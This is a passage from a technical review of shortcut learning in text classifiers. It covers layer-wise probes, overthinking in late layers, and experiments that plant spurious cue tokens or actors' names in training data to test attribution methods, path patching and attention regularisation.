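Still, the results clearly show that information can survive without affecting the output. After fine-tuning on 16,000 MultiNLI pairs, BERT's answers on HANS were about as accurate as guessing, but logistic regression could predict the correct answer from layer 23 with 72% accuracy. CCS could not, so the states don't seem to encode this information as a simple contrast between true and false. However, CCS was unstable, and its MultiNLI scores for the same model ranged from 0.52 to 0.88 over five runs. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux couldn't fully explain why the HANS score at layer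 23 fell so sharply between 1,000 and 8,000 examples.

### Stable explanations during fine-tuning

A shortcut can also develop during training. In *Reasoning Stabilization Point*, Dhayalkar (2026) tracked the attributions of two small encoders, DistilBERT and MiniLM, over five epochs (passes through the training data). These attributions explain the final output in terms of the input tokens, so they show how the model's evidence changes during training but not at which layer that evidence takes effect.

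After each epoch, Dhayalkar ranked the tokens of 500 fixed texts by the size of their attributions. The drift D_t is 1 minus the average rank correlation between epochs t − 1 and t, so it is zero if the ranking stays the same. The Reasoning Stabilization Point is the first epoch at which drift, averaged over that epoch and the next, is no higher than the median for the whole run:

$$\mathrm{RSP} = \min\Big\{t : \tfrac{1}{2}(D_t + D_{t+1}) \le \mathrm{median}(D_2, D_3, D_4, D_5)\Big\}$$

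The formula gave epoch 3 in every run, on film reviews and on QNLI, a task about whether a sentence answers a question. But the definition makes this result almost inevitable. If drift falls steadily, the median of the four values is the average of D₃ and D₄, which is also the average the formula uses for epoch 3, and the average for epoch 2 is higher. The result therefore shows that drift fell, but it isn't evidence that something special happens at epoch 3.

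Dhayalkar then added a shortcut by starting 80% of the training texts with a token that matched the label. This token's share of the attribution peaked near epoch 3, so an explanation can become stable while the model relies on a shortcut. The attributions don't indicate direction, as in several of the layer-wise methods. Accuracy on texts without the token fell, though Dhayalkar notes that it remained competitive. DistilBERT's best accuracy on QNLI was 84.6%, compared with 88.9% without the shortcut.

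### When later layers make the answer worse

Kaya and colleagues use the term overthinking for cases where a network could have given the correct label before its last layer. They call it wasteful if the final label is also correct and destructive if the final label is wrong. They measured it with six inner classifiers on a frozen VGG-16 that sorts images into 200 classes. At least one of the seven predictions, including the final output, was right for 75% of the images, but the final output was right for 59%, so overthinking was destructive for 16%.

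Stopping early would not necessarily have raised accuracy to 75%, because nobody would know which of the seven predictions to trust. The same figures imply that later layers corrected far more mistakes than they introduced. The first inner classifier was right for 24% of the images. It was right and the final output wrong for only 3% of all images, while it was wrong and the final output right for 38%.

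Kaya and colleagues compared heatmaps of the first and final predictions for some images that only the first inner classifier labelled correctly. In a picture of a partly peeled banana, the first classifier responded to the overall shape, while the final one responded to the exposed top and predicted ice cream. The misleading cue in this case took effect late in the network. The same comparison would suit text classifiers, though a few heatmaps can't establish how often such errors occur.

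Early exits became common in text classification too, mainly to save computation. In *The Right Tool for the Job* (2020), BERT-large stopped early on simple inputs and ran up to 80% faster with similar performance on five text classification and inference datasets. But according to *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks for Natural Language Processing* (2022), this method fine-tunes BERT together with its inner classifiers. Labels may therefore become readable later in an ordinary fine-tuned BERT.

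The best causal evidence that late layers can make a text classification worse comes from GPT-style models. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave such models up to 40 labelled examples before each text to be classified. In the misleading prompts, they swapped the labels consistently, for instance calling every positive review negative. They used the logit lens to read a prediction from each layer.

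With correct and incorrect examples, accuracy developed similarly in the early layers. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, it diverged between layers 13 and 14 on all but two of the datasets. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. Halawi and colleagues then removed either whole late layers or only parts of them. The table shows average accuracy over 14 datasets with incorrect examples, with standard errors of about 1.5 points:

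| | Full model | Late layers removed | Only late attention removed | Only late feed-forward parts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 37.4% | 47.7% | 47.6% | 38.0% |
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% | 44.6% | 46.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% | 46.1% | 44.4% | 44.8% |

In GPT-J, the late attention heads caused nearly all of the damage. The gains in the other two models were much smaller, and the GPT-NeoX gain is within the margin of error. With correct examples, removing GPT-J's late layers reduced accuracy only from 65.5% to 64.0%.

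Halawi and colleagues also looked for the heads that copy the wrong labels. They used an artificial task about plants, sports and animals to select five heads in GPT-J that attended to the labels of earlier examples from the same class as the new input. Removing these heads closed an average of 39% of the accuracy gap between correct and incorrect examples on the 14 other datasets, while removing five random heads barely helped.

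The final answer may not be a mistake if every example in the prompt calls a positive review negative, because a model that does the same has followed the prompt's implied instructions. But accuracy also fell when the labels were random or only half of them were correct, and stopping early helped there too, even though those examples don't define a consistent new meaning for the labels.

### The layer where answers settle

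Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, looked for the layer at which GPT-style models settle on an answer to a multiple-choice question. They used the logit lens to rank the four answer letters at every layer. If $\bar r_\ell$ is the average rank at layer ℓ of the option that the model finally chooses, the hard decision layer is the one with the largest improvement:

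$$\ell^* = \arg\max_\ell\,\big(\bar r_{\ell-1} - \bar r_\ell\big)$$

In Qwen3-4B, the average rank improved from 2.31 to 1.04 at layer 25 on QASC, a dataset that requires combining facts. A rank of 1 means that the option is already in first place, so the answer was almost always settled from that layer on. The other three models were less decisive:

| Model | Hard decision layer | QASC accuracy before it | After it | Final output |
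|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 38% | 56% | 62% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 27% | 51% | 67% |

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal suggest that developers could remove the layers above this point without losing performance on such questions. The figures don't support this for Llama, whose accuracy rose by another 14 to 17 points after it on three of the four datasets. The layer was the same on all four datasets for Qwen and Mistral but shifted on the hardest one for Llama and Granite. Each result is based on only 100 questions.

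The jump may also mark the layer where the model connects its answer to a letter, and the model may have favoured that answer earlier. When Roman numerals replaced the letters, Qwen's accuracy was 57% after layer 25 and 77% at the final layer. The logit lens also counts only the exact label, so it misses an answer that the model represents in another form.

In the experiment, which didn't include shortcuts, accuracy before the hard decision layer was often close to the 25% expected from guessing. A wrong answer read from those early layers is therefore weak evidence that the model has made a mistake that later layers must correct.

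### Irrelevant details in physics problems

A probe can work best at a different layer from the one that produces the behaviour. For *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) wrote four versions of each of 155 physics problems, changing only a detail that doesn't affect the answer. In one problem about kinetic energy, that detail is the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B gave the correct answer every time, but the probability it assigned to that answer fell to about a third of its original value when the floor area rose from 10 to 80 square metres.

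Mishra and colleagues counted a model as sensitive to a detail if the detail reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65. Qwen was sensitive in 50% of the 140 problems they labelled and Llama-3.1-8B in 23%. The effect was largest when an irrelevant number was close to the answer, such as a torque of 6.9 when the answer was 6.928. These details are distractors and may not be shortcut cues in the strict sense, because nobody has shown that they co-occurred with particular answers in training.

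A probe on Qwen's hidden states predicted this sensitivity before the model began to answer. It did best at layer 18 of 28, with an AUROC of 0.76. A classifier that used only the words of the problem scored 0.65. A simpler predictor based on how uncertain the model was about its next token scored 0.73, and the difference from the probe was within the margin of error.

To find the cause, Mishra and colleagues switched off attention heads in 20 strongly affected problems. They divided the change in the effect by its original size, so a score of 1 means that the effect disappeared:

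| Intervention | Average score |
|---|---|
| Four heads at layer 16 switched off | 1.87 |
| One of these heads (head 11) switched off | 1.85 |
| Head 11 at layer 15 switched off | 0.54 |
| Head 11 at layer 17 switched off | −0.05 |
| Random changes of equal size at layer 16 | 0.02 |

A score above 1 means the intervention reversed the effect, making the model more confident with the distracting value than with the original one. The four heads at layer 16 are therefore important for the sensitivity, but switching them off did more than restore normal behaviour. Replacing their activations with ones from a problem where the detail had little effect gave a score of 0.59.

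Intervening with the direction that the probe had learned worked less well. When Mishra and colleagues added this direction to the hidden states for problems without the effect, only 37% became sensitive, even at twice the probe's own scale. In Llama and a larger DeepSeek model, switching off heads had no reliable effect at the sites they tested. In the DeepSeek model, the tested sites included the depth at which a probe worked best, so a probe's best layer is a poor guide to where to intervene.

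### Why the depths differ

One reason is that some cues take more computation to detect than others. A network can detect a white patch in its first layer. BERT has to compare two sentences to detect that a hypothesis repeats the words of a premise. GPT-J has to match the new text to an example of the same class before it can copy that example's wrong label, which may be why the heads that do the copying are in its later layers.

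This can't be the whole explanation, because a single word can also take effect in later layers, as "amphibian" did in Zhou and colleagues' experiments on negation. A word can influence a prediction made at another position, such as BERT's [CLS] token, only after attention has carried the word's information there.

The studies also measured different things. Prediction depth shows when the final label becomes readable, but later layers may not use the features that made it readable early. Murali and colleagues showed that their networks relied on the easy image by blanking it out, which lowered accuracy. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux measured whether the correct answer was readable, but BERT's output on HANS made little use of it. Only the interventions by Halawi and colleagues and by Mishra and colleagues tested whether particular layers caused the final behaviour, and both used GPT-style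 models.

To compare depths fairly, a researcher would need to plant cues of different complexity in one encoder's training data. Readouts and patching could then show at which layer each cue starts to affect the label. A planted cue, such as an actor's name that appears mostly in favourable reviews, makes this easier because the researcher knows which word to follow.

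## Planted shortcuts traced from cue to prediction

Researchers can plant a shortcut in a classifier by training it on data in which a cue always appears with one label. They know which word the model has learned to rely on, so they can check whether an explanation highlights it and which parts of the model carry its influence. In such tests on BERT, some attribution methods find the cue almost every time, while others miss it more than half the time. The most detailed trace, in GPT-2, follows an actor's name from the first layer to an attention head in the last layer. The closest evidence from an encoder suggests that the middle layers and many heads carry the cue's influence.

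### Why planting gives a known answer

For an ordinary review, nobody knows which words a model relied on. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with an SST review containing the token "eastwood". For the same BERT model, one attribution method gave this token the highest score in the review, two gave it the lowest, and a fourth placed it in between. A developer who suspects that the model associates certain names with a label could not tell from these results whether it does.

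Testing the explanations on natural text is also inconclusive. According to *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a near-zero faithfulness score on SST can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the test can't detect a correct one. The paper therefore uses sentences with exactly one positive or negative word and deletes that word. Deleting a positive word should make the output less positive, but this expectation is based on the meaning of the sentence, and a particular model might not have used the word in its prediction.

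Planting a cue in the training data gives the researcher control over what the model learns. Bastings's team added new tokens, such as #0 and #1, to the vocabulary. They copied texts from three datasets, inserted the tokens at random positions, and set the label according to the tokens instead of the content. These copies made each training set 20% larger. There were three kinds of cue:

- **Single token:** #0 means one label and #1 the other.
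- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 determine the label only if another special token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** the label depends on whether #0 or #1 comes first.

For the two-token cues, the researchers also inserted single special tokens into ordinary texts without changing the labels. Otherwise the model might have learned to use one token alone.

They then checked that BERT had learned the cues and that nothing else in the test texts predicted the label. On new texts containing a cue, BERT's accuracy was at least 99.7% for all nine combinations of cue and dataset. A BERT model trained without the cues was right on 50% of the same texts, which is no better than guessing. A faithful explanation of BERT's predictions on these texts should therefore rank the planted tokens first. Training with the cues lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by an average of only 0.2 to 0.6 percentage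 points.

The same procedure works with an existing word only if the training data contain no counterexamples. To plant "not" as a sign of an unfavourable review, for instance, a researcher would have to remove every favourable review that contains it.

### Which methods find the cue

Bastings and colleagues measured precision, the share of the planted tokens among the highest-scoring ones. If the cue consists of two tokens and only one of them is in the top two, precision is 0.5. The table shows the results for BERT-base on SST, whose sentences average 20 tokens, and on IMDB, whose reviews are about ten times as long:

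| Method | SST, single | SST, in context | SST, ordered | IMDB, single | IMDB, in context | IMDB, ordered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
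| Integrated gradients, [MASK] baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered copies | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.71 |

The first two rows use the same gradients, with 768 numbers per token, and differ only in whether they score a token by the mean of those numbers or by the gradient's length. Positive and negative numbers cancel out in the mean, so a gradient with just two components, 3 and −3, would have a mean of 0 but a length of 4.2. The length was the best method here, although some researchers had dismissed it because it is never negative. It doesn't show which label a token supports, so it can be used to find a shortcut cue in BERT but not to determine whether the cue was corrected or kept.

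In tests by Bastings's team, integrated gradients with a zero baseline did no better than a single gradient multiplied by the embedding. Using 1,000 points on the path instead of 100 made no difference, and the choice of baseline mattered much more. This is a reason for caution about layer-wise scores that use an all-zero baseline, such as those of Ramnath and colleagues, although Bastings's team combined the scores differently and tested only the embeddings.

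Precision may not show how badly a method misses the second token of a pair. On IMDB with the token in context, integrated gradients with the [MASK] baseline had a precision of 0.64, but a reader would have had to check 109 tokens on average to find both parts of the cue. With gradient length, the average was 2, the lowest possible.

The ranking of methods also depends on the model. In an LSTM, a recurrent network, multiplying the gradient by the embedding found the single-token shortcut every time on all three datasets. Gradient length found that token 95% of the time on SST, but when the shortcut was a pair of tokens, it usually found only one of them. The researchers suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy because each layer adds its result to the incoming vector, but they did not test this. All their results come from one training run per model.

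These tests cover only explanations of the final output. They also use very strong cues, since each fully determines the label of the texts in which it was planted. A natural cue such as "not" competes with other evidence, and a shortcut such as the overlap between a premise and a hypothesis can't be seen in any single token.

### Actors' names in film reviews

To find out how a model processes a planted cue, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names in film reviews. They trained GPT-2 to classify reviews after linking a "good" actor to positive reviews and a "bad" actor to negative ones. The link was present in only 72 of 24,862 training reviews, or about 0.3%. (The paper gives the share as 0.03%, which doesn't match its own counts.)

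They then replaced a name in the test reviews with the name of the actor linked to the opposite label:

| Test reviews | Accuracy with the original name | Accuracy with the planted name |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.09% | 54.30% ("bad" actor) |
| Negative | 69.91% | 33.43% ("good" actor) |

Changing the name therefore made the model mislabel at least 35% of the positive reviews and 52% of the negative reviews that it had previously labelled correctly. With the "good" actor, it labelled two thirds of the negative reviews as positive. Evidently, a cue that is very rare in the training data can still have a large effect.

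The model was not a strong classifier, scoring 69.91% on negative reviews. A name can more easily outweigh weak evidence from the rest of a review, so the effect might be smaller in a more accurate model. The planted names are still good test cases because the researcher knows which word changed and which way the label should move.

### Path patching, step by step

In ordinary patching, the change spreads through every later part of the model. This can show that the first feed-forward block matters, for example, but not which later component uses its output. Path patching measures the effect along one route at a time. For the actors' names, it works as follows:

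1. Run the classifier on a review with the original name and on the same review with the planted name. Save the output of every attention head and feed-forward block in both runs.
2. Choose a sender and a receiver, such as an early feed-forward block and a late attention head. Run the original review again with the sender's output from the planted-name run. Keep the other components between the two at their original values, so that the change can reach the receiver only directly, and save the receiver's new output.
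3. Run the original review once more, insert the receiver's new output, and measure how far the difference between the two label scores has moved.

Researchers usually search backwards from the classification layer. They first treat it as the receiver to find the components that affect the label directly. In the next round, they treat those components as the receivers to find where their information comes from.

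In GPT-2, Eshuijs and colleagues found two main stages. The first feed-forward block adds information beyond the token's identity to the hidden state at the name's position, and later parts of the model can use this information. Head 11.2 (head 2 in layer 11, the last layer) then attends to the name from the position where the model makes its prediction, and pushes the output towards the actor's label.

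Eshuijs's team measured how much of the shortcut this circuit explains by calculating the share of the names' effect that it restored. Suppose the score for "positive" leads by 2 points with the original name and trails by 1 point with the "bad" actor. The name has an effect of 3 points, and a circuit that moves the lead from 2 to 0.5 accounts for half of it. In the two reported tests, the circuit restored 57% and 69% of the effect. It is therefore the main route, but a substantial part of the effect passes through components outside it.

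The key heads also differed between trained models, so a researcher who identifies head 11.2 as key in one model has to search again after repeating the training.

### Head-based Token Attribution

The same paper introduces Head-based Token Attribution (HTA), which traces the contribution of selected attention heads back to the input tokens. It relies on the fact that a head's output at the prediction position is a sum with one part per token. If d is the direction in the hidden state that separates "positive" from "negative", then the part that comes from position j moves the label by roughly

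$$c_j = a_j\,(v_j W_O)\cdot d$$

where a_j and v_j are the attention weight and the value at position j, and W_O is the matrix that converts the head's result into an update of the hidden state. Suppose a head puts 40% of its attention on an actor's name and 10% on "dull", and that their values point towards "negative" with strengths of 5 and 1. The name contributes 2.0 points towards "negative" and "dull" only 0.1. Attention weights alone would give a ratio of four to one instead of twenty to one, and they wouldn't show the direction.

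Eshuijs's team compared HTA with LIME and integrated gradients and found it effective at detecting the planted names. However, LIME and integrated gradients estimate a token's effect on the output through every route in the model, while HTA covers only the heads the researcher has selected. This makes HTA more specific about the mechanism, but it also gives HTA an advantage in the comparison if path patching has already identified the heads that respond to the names. A developer looking for an unknown shortcut doesn't know which heads respond to it.

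HTA also has the problem of mixed hidden states, because it assigns each contribution to a position rather than a word. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studied prompt cues, such as a suggested answer, in newer GPT-style models and found that these cues act through a small set of heads in the middle and late layers. Some of these heads attended to the cue itself, while others attended mostly to other tokens but still strongly affected the answer, because they passed on what earlier heads had collected. If applied to one of these latter heads, HTA would give a high score to a token that isn't part of the cue.

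In Eshuijs's experiments, switching off the identified heads weakened the shortcut, which supports the claim that they help cause it. A developer who uses this as a repair has to check accuracy on ordinary reviews too, because a head that responds to actors' names may also respond to words that do justify a label. Some of the shortcut may remain, since 31% to 43% of the effect bypassed the circuit.

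### In what sense the decision is premature

Eshuijs and colleagues describe these heads as making premature decisions, because they push the model towards a label before it has processed the complete input. In their circuit, GPT-2 enriches the name in the first layer, but head 11.2 writes the name's effect into the prediction position in the last layer. The circuit therefore does not show GPT-2 settling on a label in its first layers and later layers failing to correct it.

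An early readout at the prediction position could therefore miss the shortcut. If most of the name's influence arrives through head 11.2, a readout at layer 5 might give the label that the rest of the review supports, and the final layer would reverse it. State scoring at layer 5 would probably still highlight the name, because head 11.2 uses the state at the name's position.

The decision is also premature because it is made without later context. If a review begins "With this actor I expected the worst, and I was wrong", GPT-2's state at the actor's name can't contain information from later words at any layer. Head 11.2 can change how much it attends to the name, because the prediction position has access to the whole review. But the content it copies from the name's position stays the same whatever follows.

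Because the mistake arises in a late layer, the model is also limited in how it can correct it. After head 11.2, only the feed-forward part of layer 11 and the classification layer remain, and neither can collect more information from the review. The name doesn't fit well as either a corrected or a kept cue, since both categories require a cue that drives the label readable at an early layer, and the name is present early but causes the wrong prediction only in layer 11.

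### What may differ in an encoder

In BERT, later layers could use the words after an actor's name (such as "is wonderful for once" after "this actor") to revise the state at the name's position before [CLS] collects anything from it. GPT-2 lacks this opportunity for correction, though encoders may not use it. GPT-2's design doesn't require the late timing, since the prediction position could have attended to the name in the first layer.

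*Deneb-Vritra* (Khan, P and Shaik, 2026) provides the closest causal evidence from an encoder. It studies Laya, a 28-layer model with 421 million parameters based on ModernBERT, a newer relative of BERT. Laya reads a text together with several answer options, each with a short name and a description, such as "billing" followed by a sentence about what counts as a billing problem. A marker token in front of each option plays a role similar to [CLS], and the model computes the option's score from that token's final state.

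The researchers moved each option's name to another option's description. The description defines the correct answer, so a model that follows the name answers incorrectly. The researchers had not planted this cue in the training data, but they knew which answer it favoured. The released version of Laya followed the name on 52.7% of 951 questions, and a version they fine-tuned did so on 58.8%.

They then blocked attention from each marker to its own option's name in the fine-tuned version. On a sample of 320 questions, doing this in layers 14 to 17 reduced the share of name-based answers from 66.9% to 16.2%. Accuracy with the names in their original places barely changed (90.3% to 90.0%). Blocking attention to the question or to the other options had little effect.

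Patching gave a similar location. The next table shows how much of the lost margin for the correct option came back when Khan and colleagues copied states from the run with the original names into the run with the swapped ones, on two of their four sets of options:

| States copied after layer | 12 | 15 | 16 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the markers | 4% | 41% | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| At the names | 93% | 90% | 56% | 17% | 0% |

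Up to layer 15, the misleading information is still mainly at the names, so repairing the names works. By layer 20 it has moved to the markers, and repairing the names hardly helps. This transfer happens in the middle of the encoder. The model could still have corrected the error in the 11 layers after layer 16, but in most of the conflicts it did not.

The shortcut also depends on more heads in Laya than in GPT-2. Switching off the most influential head in Laya reduced name-based answers by 8.8 percentage points. On the two sets of options not used to rank the heads, switching off the top 20 only reduced the share of name-based answers from 75.0% to 65.0%. Switching off the top 80 reduced it to 29.4%, but accuracy with the original names fell from 90.3% to 41.9%. Disabling a few heads would therefore be a poor repair for this model. An attention heatmap would not have identified the most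 influential heads either, because a head's attention to the names was uncorrelated with its effect on the shortcut (0.01 across 448 heads).

Khan's team also fine-tuned a version on data in which some names were random or attached to the wrong descriptions. This version followed the name on only 10.9% of the questions. But when the team blocked the markers' attention to the descriptions in versions trained this way, the share rose to between 56% and 58%. Training had made the descriptions influence the answers more, although the model still read the names. A heatmap of the names might not reveal this form of correction.

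These results come from one architecture and synthetic questions. Of the 12 scorable predictions the researchers had written down, 9 failed, including one that the encoder would read the names in the first third of its layers. A fine-tuned BERT-base may not use its layers in the same proportion.

### Training BERT to attend to other words

If a shortcut works through attention, a developer might try to direct attention to better words during training. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested this in BERT and DeBERTa with rationales that people had marked in film reviews. The method is called attention regularisation, and it adds a penalty to the usual loss:

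$$L = L_{\text{label}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(a_t-h_t)^2$$

Here a_t is the attention from [CLS] to token t in the last layer, averaged over the heads, and h_t is the target, which is higher for words in the human rationale. λ is the weight of the penalty. This is one of five penalties tried with the human rationales.

As a control, the researchers trained models to attend to random words, equal in number to the words in the human rationales. On ordinary data, random words often improved the models about as much as human rationales did, which the researchers attribute to noise that keeps a model from overfitting. When they shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to learn, models without a penalty began to overfit, while models with one did not, whether they were trained to attend to human rationales or random words.

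For the planted cue, they used punctuation. In some of the 500 training reviews, they changed the full stops and question marks to exclamation marks if the review was positive, and the full stops and exclamation marks to question marks if it was negative. They tested the models on unmodified reviews and on reviews with the punctuation reversed, so that a positive review had question marks. The table shows the macro F1 for BERT with the penalty above:

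| Training reviews with the cue | Test reviews | No penalty | Random words | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Unmodified | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 25% | Reversed cue | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 50% | Unmodified | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 50% | Reversed cue | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 75% | Unmodified | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| 75% | Reversed cue | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Human rationales clearly helped on unmodified reviews when the cue was common in training. With 75% of the training reviews modified, BERT without the penalty was only slightly better than guessing on reviews without the cue, while BERT with human rationales still classified most of them correctly. Random words gave almost no benefit, so noise can't explain this gain.

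When the punctuation contradicted the review, BERT still almost always predicted the label that matched the punctuation, for a macro F1 of 0.01. The rationales therefore helped BERT learn about sentiment as well, but did not teach it to disregard the exclamation marks. Nothing in the labels encouraged it to do so, since the planted punctuation never indicated the wrong label in training.

DeBERTa was less susceptible. When 75% of the reviews were modified and the penalty was based on absolute differences, human rationales raised its score on the reversed reviews from 0.05 to 0.37, compared with 0.20 for random words. But 0.37 is an average of three runs with a standard deviation of 0.24, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain.

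The penalty may have done so little against the reversed cue in BERT because it constrains only the last layer. By then, the states of [CLS] and the rationale words may already contain information about the punctuation from the eleven layers below, so BERT could attend to exactly the words that people had marked and still receive the cue. Herrewijnen and colleagues also tried a version that combines the attention of all layers, and it did not change the results significantly.

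They used SHAP to see whether the explanations changed along with the behaviour. With 75% modified reviews, the probability that BERT's attention ranked a word from the human rationale above another word rose from 0.49 to 0.69. For SHAP scores, it rose only from 0.54 to 0.55, although the model had become much better at classifying unmodified reviews. However, the comparison measures agreement with human rationales, not how highly SHAP ranked the planted punctuation. Ranking the exclamation and question marks, as Bastings's team did with their special tokens, would be a more direct test of whether SHAP detects the change.
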